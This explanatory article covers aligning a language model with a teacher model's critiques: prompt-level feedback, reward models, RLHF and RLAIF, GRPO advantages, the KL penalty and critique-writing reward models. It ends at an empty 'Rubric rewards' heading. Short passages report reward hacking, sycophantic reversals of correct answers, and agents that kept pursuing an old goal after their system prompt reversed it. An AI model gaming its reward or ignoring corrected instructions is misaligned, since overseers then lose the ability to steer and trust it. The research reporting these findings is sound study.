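# Reward models built from a teacher model's feedback as a way to align a performer model

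## What are a performer model, a teacher model and a reward model?

Developers of language models often use one model to correct another. The *performer* is the model whose behaviour they want to improve; it answers questions, writes code or holds conversations. The *teacher* is a model that evaluates the performer's output. Its written comments on one output are a *critique*, which may include a score. Developers can add the critique to the performer's prompt. They can also collect many of the teacher's judgements and train a *reward model* to predict how highly the teacher would rate an output. They then use the reward model's scores to adjust the performer's weights, the numbers in the network that determine how it responds to any input. Developers hope this training will align the performer, that is, bring its behaviour into line with what they intend, and that the effect will last longer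 than that of a critique in a prompt.

Papers also call the performer a policy, actor or student, and the teacher a critic, judge, expert or verifier. "Critic" is ambiguous because reinforcement learning researchers also use the word for a network that estimates how much reward to expect. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, uses it in this second sense.

Suppose a performer answers medical questions too confidently. Someone writes that they get a tight feeling in the chest after large meals and asks what it is. The performer replies that it is acid reflux and recommends an antacid. The teacher criticizes the answer for treating reflux as certain when it is only likely. It adds that heart trouble can feel much the same, and that the performer should state how sure it is and which symptoms call for a doctor. The critique is good, but its effect depends on where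 the developer uses it.

### Where the critique can go

The easiest way to apply feedback is through the prompt, which is called *prompt-level feedback*. The developer adds the critique to the conversation and has the performer try again, or puts a standing instruction to state uncertainty at the top of every conversation. This doesn't change the performer's weights, so it goes back to its old behavior in a new conversation without the added text.

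The developer can also use the critique to make a training example. The performer rewrites its reflux answer using the critique, and the developer keeps the question and the rewritten answer but discards the critique. Once there are enough of these pairs, the developer trains the performer to reproduce the rewrites. This is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on samples of the desired output. It changes the performer's weights, so the performer no longer needs to see the critique. But the examples contain only answers worth copying, with no information about how much worse the confident answer was.

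A *reward* is a number that represents the quality of an output. The flat diagnosis might score 0.2, and an answer that gives the likely cause, admits doubt and lists the warning signs might score 0.8. The prompted teacher can provide this number directly during training, which is called a *direct judge reward*. The number can also come from a reward model, which developers train on a collection of the teacher's past judgements by penalising it when it ranks two answers differently from the teacher.

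In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sort the field by when written feedback takes effect, and they name persistence as the key difference. Feedback given while the model is in use redirects one episode, but using the same feedback for training changes the model's weights and so affects every later interaction. In their example, a coding agent uses error messages from a failed test to guide its next attempt at a repair, and developers can later fine-tune the agent on its collected successes and failures.

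Tayal and colleagues also describe a drawback they call compression. Reducing a critique to a score of 0.2, for example, removes any information about heart trouble that the performer could have used.

### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains the performer using scores for its own answers. The performer receives a question and writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. The teacher or the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the performer's weights to make the better-scoring answers a little more probable and the worse-scoring ones a little less. The updated performer then repeats the process with new questions. Nobody shows it a correct answer. It learns only from text it wrote itself, so this training can strengthen a habit of admitting doubt only if the performer already admits doubt occasionally.

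Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated in November 2026, explains how this differs from classic reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a game player takes a long chain of actions. With a language model, one prompt and one response are usually a complete episode, and the reward covers the whole response. So if the teacher liked the warning about heart trouble but disliked the opening sentence, a single number has to reflect both opinions, and the simplest algorithms then push the probability of every word in the answer in the same direction.

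The usual objective adds a restraint to the pursuit of reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts, and $y$ is a response.
- $\theta$ stands for the performer's weights, which are what training changes.
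- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the *policy*: the probability that the performer, with weights $\theta$, writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The dot in $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means all possible responses together.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that response.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over prompts from the collection in the outer case and over the performer's own responses in the inner one. The sign $\sim$ reads "drawn from".
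- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the performer as it stood before this stage of training.
- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses the performer now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed.
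- $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward.

The term with $\beta$ in it is the *KL penalty*. If training has raised the probability of an answer from 1% to 4%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty effectively lowers that answer's reward by about 0.14. The penalty is there because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking.

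The value of $\beta$ can change which response the trained performer prefers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the exact solution in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the performer is initially 20 times as likely to give the flat diagnosis, which has a reward of 0.2, as the careful answer, which has a reward of 0.8. With $\beta$ at 1, the flat diagnosis is still 11 times as likely. At 0.2 the two are about equally likely, and at 0.1 the careful answer is 20 times as likely as the flat one. The teacher's opinion is the same in all three cases. Real training only approximates this solution, but the example shows why a weak result doesn't prove that the teacher is weak.

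Some developers leave out the penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, set $\beta$ to zero. The remark is about training on verifiable rewards, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, which doesn't require a learned reward model that could be exploited.

### Four answers to one question

Is 0.4 a good score? For a hard question it may be the best the performer can do, and for an easy one it may be poor. Training algorithms therefore work with the *advantage* of a response, which is how much better it did than one would have expected. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, trains an extra network to supply the expectation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network. The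 performer answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines $\sigma$ as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If four answers to the chest question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.45. The squared distances from it are 0.0625, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.1225, which average 0.0475, so $\sigma$ is about 0.218.

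| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is reflux; take an antacid | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| Probably reflux, with no other cause named | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| It could be many things; ask a doctor | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Probably reflux, with a stated level of confidence and the signs of heart trouble | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

The update makes the last answer more probable and the other three less probable, especially the flat diagnosis. The two middling answers get the same reward, so the update discourages them equally, even though one is still too sure, the other is too vague to help, and the teacher would have written quite different critiques of them.

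An answer's score matters only relative to the other scores in its group. A teacher that marked every answer 0.1 higher would produce the same advantages, so uniform leniency does no harm. If all four answers scored the same, the group would provide no training signal for the performer.

Lambert points out that dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the differences in groups whose scores barely differ. Scores of 0.44, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 yield advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, nearly as strong as those in the table, although a gap of 0.02 may be only noise in the teacher's marking. One variant of GRPO skips the division and uses the third column of the table unchanged. Lambert adds that this has a drawback, because some low-variation groups are hard questions on which a single answer succeeded, and those are worth learning from.

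### From human comparisons to AI feedback

Researchers developed reward models because people do not have time to judge everything an agent does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which in some settings they found easier than giving numerical scores. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions while people continued to compare new clips. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text and added a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.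 By 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT had turned the idea into a standard recipe, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI first trained the model to imitate good answers, then fitted a reward model to human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, according to Lambert. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods.

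*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper Anthropic published in December 2022, used a model to judge harmfulness, with human supervision limited to about ten written principles and a few worked examples. The model criticised its own answers to harmful requests using a principle, then rewrote them. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then rewrote the answer to advise against hacking as an invasion of privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites, partly to reduce the trial and error needed in the next stage. In that stage, a model compared pairs of answers against a principle, and its choices, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained the reward model for reinforcement learning. The researchers called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues,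 2024) compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for RLHF, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI feedback eventually "became the default", according to Lambert's 2026 lecture *Lecture 7*, which puts the cost of a human preference label at one to ten dollars or more and that of an AI label at under a cent. Leading companies still use human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage.

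### How much, and for how long

A researcher comparing how well a reward and a prompt align the performer needs to measure both how much the performer changes and how long the change lasts. An experiment can easily measure one while appearing to measure both. To measure how much the performer changes, the researcher can count how many medical answers state their uncertainty before and after, or calculate the KL divergence from the starting model. To measure how long the change lasts, the researcher has to remove the instruction or the teacher, switch from medicine to tax law, have a user insist on a straight answer, or train the performer further on something unrelated, and then count again. *Durability* here means how well the new behaviour holds up under those tests.

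The size of a change in the performer's behavior doesn't depend on whether the change is stored in its weights. A blunt instruction in the prompt may make nearly every answer state its uncertainty, but have no effect once somebody deletes it. A cautious training run with a large $\beta$ may shift the performer only slightly, but in every conversation. When Tayal and colleagues write that a training signal "permanently reshapes the policy", they mean that the change is stored in the weights. Whether it lasts has to be measured, since later training can move the same weights again and a user's prompt still affects a trained model.

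## How much can feedback in the prompt achieve, and where does it stop?

A developer can use a teacher's critique in several ways without changing the performer's weights. The performer can revise the answer that the teacher criticised, or save the lesson and reread it before later tasks. The developer can also collect many critiques and have a model rewrite the performer's standing instructions to reflect them.

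### Revising one answer

In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single model is both performer and teacher. It answers a question, criticises the answer, then writes a new one with the first answer and the criticism in its prompt. It can repeat this cycle. Tayal and colleagues credit the method with substantial gains on a range of text-generation tasks. They also point out that self-criticism can't supply information the model lacks. If the model hasn't learned that heart trouble can feel like reflux, it will omit this from both the answer and the criticism.

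Programming is a good place to measure this because automatic tests show whether a revision is better. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, as the performer and trained a second copy as a critic. They first fine-tuned the critic on critiques that a model had written with access to the test results. Then they trained it with GRPO. The critic wrote several critiques of each program, the performer revised the program once for each critique, and a critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. The performer's weights never changed. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

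| Critic | Rounds | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.88 | – | – |
| Same model, untrained | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Same model, untrained | 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 |
| Trained critic | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Trained critic | 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After one round, GPT-4o's critiques had fixed slightly more programs than the trained critic's, but they had also broken more than twice as many. Much of the critic's improvement from training came from learning to leave working programs alone.

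Xie and colleagues describe revision with two probabilities. Let $p_{cc}$ be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after a critique, and $p_{cw}$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If a share $p_t$ of answers is correct after round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\,p_{cc} + (1-p_t)\,p_{cw}$$

Their example of a strong critic has $p_{cc}=0.9$ and $p_{cw}=0.3$, which raises a performer from 10% correct to 36% in one round. If the two probabilities stay fixed, more rounds move the share of correct answers towards $p_{cw}/(1-p_{cc}+p_{cw})$, here 75%. The same critic makes a performer that starts above 75% worse, because that performer has more correct answers to spoil.

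The results were similar on MBPP+, a set of easier problems. The performer solved 77.83% unaided. One round of self-criticism repaired 3.49% of the programs and broke another 3.49%, so the score did not change. Five rounds of self-criticism lowered it to 76.03%, and five rounds of GPT-4o's critiques lowered it to 74.60%. With the trained critic, the performer ended at 78.68%, less than a point above its unaided score.

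The critic apparently doesn't have to be stronger than the performer. The trained critic raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 20.61% to 25.45% on CodeContests over five rounds. On a third benchmark, though, the untrained critic helped GPT-4o more than the trained one did.

The developer can also train the performer to make better use of criticism. Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2024), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, let Llama models attempt a constrained writing task several times, with an automatic critique after each failure, and rewarded the best attempt. Llama 3's success rate on the training tasks rose from 86.3% to 92.8%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores without the written critiques. On new tasks, the best version reached only 85.2%, up from 84.2% before training. It still needed a critic, since these rates count the best of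 up to 20 attempts.

### Keeping the lesson

In Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues, an agent attempts a task, writes down what went wrong, and reads its notes before trying again. Tayal and colleagues report that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They also describe ExpeL, which compares successes with failures to find general rules, and Voyager, which stores skills as working programs.

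A critique saved to memory can keep affecting the performer after the conversation ends, even if it is wrong. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) tested the effect of bad rules by planting them in the written playbook of a small Qwen model. A rule to round results to the nearest ten cut its arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 27%, and a rule to write counts in words cut its score on counting questions from 90% to 0%. The model ignored a third bad rule, about navigation questions, so anyone who adds a lesson to memory has to check whether the performer follows it.

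Even a sound lesson can turn up in the wrong place. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that language agents overgeneralise from benign interactions.

### Rewriting the standing prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated what a patient prompt writer does by hand. Their method keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch of training tasks.
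2. Record the performer's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of failed criteria.
3. Show all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If the average score rises, add the prompt to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

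In the first step, the method finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation task, discards any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and draws from the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it alone solves two hard problems, and later prompts can inherit its approach. On four tasks, this selection rule brought an average gain of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always rewriting the current best prompt.

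The same paper compares GEPA with GRPO on an open model, Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts at each task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
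| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, though one of those wins was close to a tie. It lost on AIME by about two problems out of only 30. This is real evidence for prompting, but GEPA received the error messages while GRPO received only the score. Some of GEPA's lead may therefore come from richer information and have little to do with whether the lesson ends up in a prompt or in the weights. GRPO's gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts is also surprisingly small. Agrawal and colleagues tried both training a small set of added weights and full fine-tuning, with similar results. PUPA is the only one of the six tasks that looks much like an alignment problem, and none of them tests durability.

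Prompting also works on models that a developer can reach only through a company's interface. The developer can read the new prompt, delete a bad line or restore an earlier version, while removing one lesson from trained weights is much harder. Prompts can also move between models. For example, the prompts GEPA produced for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.03 to 62.03.

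Long conversations are harder, because an early mistake may not cause visible problems until much later. In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) had a teacher comment on every turn and forecast whether the conversation would succeed. A second model then rewrote the prompt using current and past feedback. The success rate for booking hotels, trains and similar services for simulated users rose from 42.0% to 61.9%. On database queries that the user reveals piece by piece, average accuracy rose from 33.3% to 47.7%. The same models scored 74.3% when they received the whole request at once, so the rewritten prompt closed about a third of the gap.

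### Limits of the prompt

Feedback in the prompt does not change the performer's weights, so even a memory or a standing prompt works only as long as somebody keeps supplying the text. The developer can remove this need by training the performer to answer as if the text were still there, which is called self-distillation.

Models can also follow an instruction less closely over time, even while it is still in the prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each under its own instruction, such as to reply only in French. Over eight rounds, LLaMA2-chat-70B obeyed its instruction less and less and began to follow the other chatbot's. In a smaller model, attention to the instruction, meaning the weight the model gives it when picking the next word, fell with each new turn.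 The researchers hypothesized that this drop in attention causes the drop in obedience, but they showed only that the two occur together.

Newer models keep simple rules far better. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. At turn 12, six of the models scored between 88% and 100%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 54%. When a model broke its rule, the researchers used a copy of the conversation to ask it what the rule was. It could state the rule in 70 of 79 cases, so most failures were in applying the rule rather than recalling it. Restating the rule just before the answer recovered 62% of the lost compliance.

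A general manner seems much harder to keep up than a checkable rule. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Other models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. The decline slowed by 87% when a monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with the target and wrote a specific correction for the next reply, much like a teacher's critique. The average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, partly before the first correction could take effect.

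Admitting doubt is probably more like a manner than a bullet-point rule, since little in an ordinary conversation reminds the performer to do it. If so, the persona result is the better guide for alignment, but none of these studies tested that directly.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) dispute that drift grows without limit. They measured how far the word probabilities of three open models differed from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for sticking to the user's goal. The gap levelled off over about ten turns, and reminders reduced it. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the estimated level at which it settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. However, ten turns is short, and the simulated students were still drifting at turn 28. A gap that stops growing may also already be too large.

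The content of the context can matter more than its length. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions. The newer models, from 2025, kept to their goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, several continued its drift. In another test, the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Editing an agent's instructions halfway through a job could therefore fail to correct it.

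A prompt also has limited room for corrections. *@skills* (2026) cites a test in which the best model followed only 68% of 500 instructions given at once. Placement also affects compliance. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models obeyed the same instructions 26% of the time when the instructions appeared in a tool's description and 65% when the researchers repeated them. Even harmless-looking text can sharply lower a score. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find such additions, and a few lines of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's result on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the instructions instead of a number.

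A prompt mostly draws out what the model has already learned. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini under an optimised prompt with HuatuoGPT-II, a smaller model fine-tuned on medical data. Experts preferred GPT-4o mini in 86.7% of comparisons on general medicine. Its preference rate dropped by 41% on traditional Chinese medicine, though experts still preferred it more often than HuatuoGPT-II. The researchers expect that subject to be rare in GPT-4o mini's training data. The two systems start from different base models, so this is weak evidence for comparing prompting with training. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since it also builds on what the performer already does.

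### Limits of the feedback

Other failures come from the teacher, and a reward model trained on the same teacher's judgements would share them. The clearest case is a critic that lacks the information to find the error. When Qwen2.5-Coder criticised its own programs after reading the test results, it solved 11.76% of the CodeContests problems after one revision, as many as with the trained critic. When it criticised them without the results, it solved 8.36%. With the raw test results and no critique, it solved 8.97%, so having a model interpret the results also helped.

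*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares an uninformed judge with an informed one over one round of repair. The informed judge raised the share of satisfied constraints on an instruction-following test from 70% to 88%, and the share of correct answers to factual questions from 73% to 78%. On school mathematics the gap was only one point, 85% against 86%, perhaps because the problem contains everything a judge needs. If a teacher misses the danger signs in the chest-pain answer, it will write a useless critique and also score the answer too high.

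A performer may also follow a critique that is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model gave up 22–32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between answers.

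*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to score this. A *false reversal* is when an agent breaks correct work because of mistaken criticism, and a *successful correction* is when it fixes a real fault after valid criticism. With rates $p_{FR}$ and $p_{SC}$,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-p_{FR})+p_{SC}}{2}$$

An agent that ignores all feedback scores 0.5. The chemistry model's rates give a score between 0.37 and 0.42, so by this measure it would have done better ignoring the feedback. This slightly overstates the harm, since a model changes some answers on any second attempt. The model had also received only a verdict, without reasons.

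A reward model can learn the teacher's false verdict, but the performer's obedience to that verdict is a problem specific to prompting. This is because in reinforcement learning the performer never reads the verdict, and each update draws on the scores of many answers.

Averaging can protect a rewritten prompt too. Lin and colleagues flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the external success signals that their teacher received. Flipping a share $q$ of yes-or-no signals at random multiplies the average signal by $1-2q$, which is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 in these three cases. With up to 40% flipped, the prompts improved almost as much as with clean signals. They did worse at 60%, where most of the signals were wrong. The result at 40% is better than averaging alone would suggest, and the researchers attribute this to the teacher's turn-by-turn comments, which didn't depend on the corrupted signal. But these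 errors were random. If a teacher overlooks heart trouble in every answer, averaging won't remove that error from a prompt or a reward model.

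## How are a teacher's critiques turned into a reward model?

Suppose the performer's reflux answer also recommends an exact dose of antacid, on which medical sources disagree. The teacher writes: "You sounded certain about a disputed dose, and you left out the signs of heart trouble." To build a reward model, a developer has to turn thousands of comments like this into something a model can learn to predict. The usual procedure has five steps:

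1. Give the performer a set of questions and sample two or more answers to each.
2. Have the teacher critique the answers.
3. Reduce the critiques to comparisons ("the second answer is better") or scores.
4. Train the reward model to reproduce those comparisons or scores.
5. Train the performer by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

The third step discards most of the critique, which Tayal and colleagues call compression. Researchers have tried to keep more of the critique by changing the reward model's input, the text it generates and which parts of an answer it scores.

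### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

Lee and colleagues used the teacher's comments only to get better comparisons. They showed the teacher two answers and asked it to explain which was better. They added the explanation to the prompt and measured how likely the teacher was to write "1" or "2" next. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeated this with the order swapped and averaged the results. This gives a label such as 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of the first answer. The explanation can improve the label but isn't given to the reward model.

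A *scalar reward model* is usually a language model with a small added layer, the reward head, that outputs one number instead of the next word. To train it on comparisons, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

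Here $y^+$ is the answer the teacher preferred, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the careful answer 1.2 and the flat diagnosis 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of one minus the probability, so a pair scored in the wrong order changes the reward model more than a pair scored in the right order.

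The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a single score means nothing by itself. If the label records only which answer the teacher preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap in that answer's favor grows, even if the teacher barely preferred it. The softer labels that Lee and colleagues used correct this. For a label of 0.6 to 0.4, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, so the reward model can learn how sure the teacher was.

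The label still doesn't include the dose. A reward model can recover the teacher's reason if answers that admit doubt about disputed doses win across thousands of pairs. But it can just as well learn anything else the winning answers share, such as greater length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that such reward models pick up. The critique would have ruled out length as the reason. Losing that information may partly explain why, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a reward model trained only on scores stopped being a reliable guide much sooner than one trained on the full written feedback.

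### Reward models that read or write critiques

The simplest way to keep the critique is to attach it to the answer in the reward model's input. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested this on *RewardBench*, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. A reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama got 54.5% of the test's reasoning pairs right without critiques and 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. With critiques from the much weaker Llama 2 7B, it got 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. A 35-billion-parameter reward model gained about two points from the same weak critiques, perhaps because it could ignore the bad ones. Every answer needs a new critique before it can be scored, so the teacher must run throughout the performer's training.

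A *generative reward model* avoids this by writing the critique itself. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built one called CLoud in three steps. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger teacher. They then replaced the teacher's critiques in the training data with ones the fine-tuned model had written. Finally, they added a reward head that reads the question, the answer and the critique, and trained everything together:

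$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLoud}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,\hat c^+)-r(x,y^-,\hat c^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

Here $\hat c^+$ and $\hat c^-$ are the model's own critiques of the two answers. The second term keeps the model able to write critiques, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

CLoud scored 4.65 points higher on RewardBench than a scalar reward model of the same size at 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points higher at 70 billion. The second step was essential. A reward head trained on the teacher's polished critiques did much worse, because in use it had to score answers using the model's own rougher critiques. CLoud's advantage was smaller when Ankner and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. It raised the chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 at 70 billion.

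Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a reward head. Their model, GenRM, checks a solution step by step and then answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the probability of the word "Yes", averaged over $K$ separately written critiques $c_k$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c_k)$$

GenRM normally used 32 critiques. In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each with 20% off for buying both, and a wrong solution charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A scalar reward model gave this solution 0.999, and GenRM gave it 0.0015. On a harder algebra problem, the scalar model gave a wrong solution 0.827 and GenRM gave it 0.438, so GenRM rejected it much less decisively than the first.

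To get critiques for training, Zhang and colleagues gave a model a correct reference solution and kept the critiques that reached the right verdict. Without the reference, many of the surviving critiques were poor, since a guess at the verdict is right half the time. When the resulting reward model, GenRM, chose among several of Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to school mathematics problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Training such a model to judge advice about chest pain is harder because there is often no single reference answer.

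Both methods take their critiques from another model. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Critic-RM, which trains a model on its own critiques. It starts from pairs of answers with preference labels, mostly from people. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers drop any pair where the average scores disagree with the label, then have the same model rank or summarise the remaining critiques to improve their quality. Training starts with writing critiques and shifts to predicting rewards in the last pass over the data, because reward heads overfit quickly.

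Yu and colleagues trained several designs on the same preference pairs with the same base model, which allows a fair comparison:

| Design | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B as a prompted judge, no training | 84.0 |
| Scalar reward model | 86.4 |
| Reward model that reads another model's critique | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques, average of 32 | 91.0 |

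CLoud's lead over the scalar model is only 1.2 points here, much smaller than in its own paper. Critic-RM's larger lead seems to come from filtering, since accuracy dropped when the researchers skipped it. They tested only one base model. Writing a critique before every score also makes the reward model slower.

The filter checks only a critique's score, not its reasons, so it would pass a critique that gives the flat diagnosis a low score for its abrupt tone, although the real fault is the missing heart warning. Training a judge by reinforcement learning has the same weakness when the only reward is for picking the right winner. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, used the one- or two-sentence reasons that human annotators had written with their choices. A copy of the judge was shown the annotator's reason,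 and the judge was trained to match that copy's word probabilities without seeing the reason itself. In one case the annotator had called a legal explanation "difficult to read", and the copy that saw this comment put almost all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion to consider. Judges trained this way were 2 to 9 points more accurate on subjective questions than judges rewarded only for the right verdict. On objective questions, where the deciding criterion is usually obvious, the two methods had similar accuracy.

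All these designs use the critique to produce a better score. The performer still receives only the score, so it has to learn by trial and error that the dose was one of the problems.

### Rubric rewards

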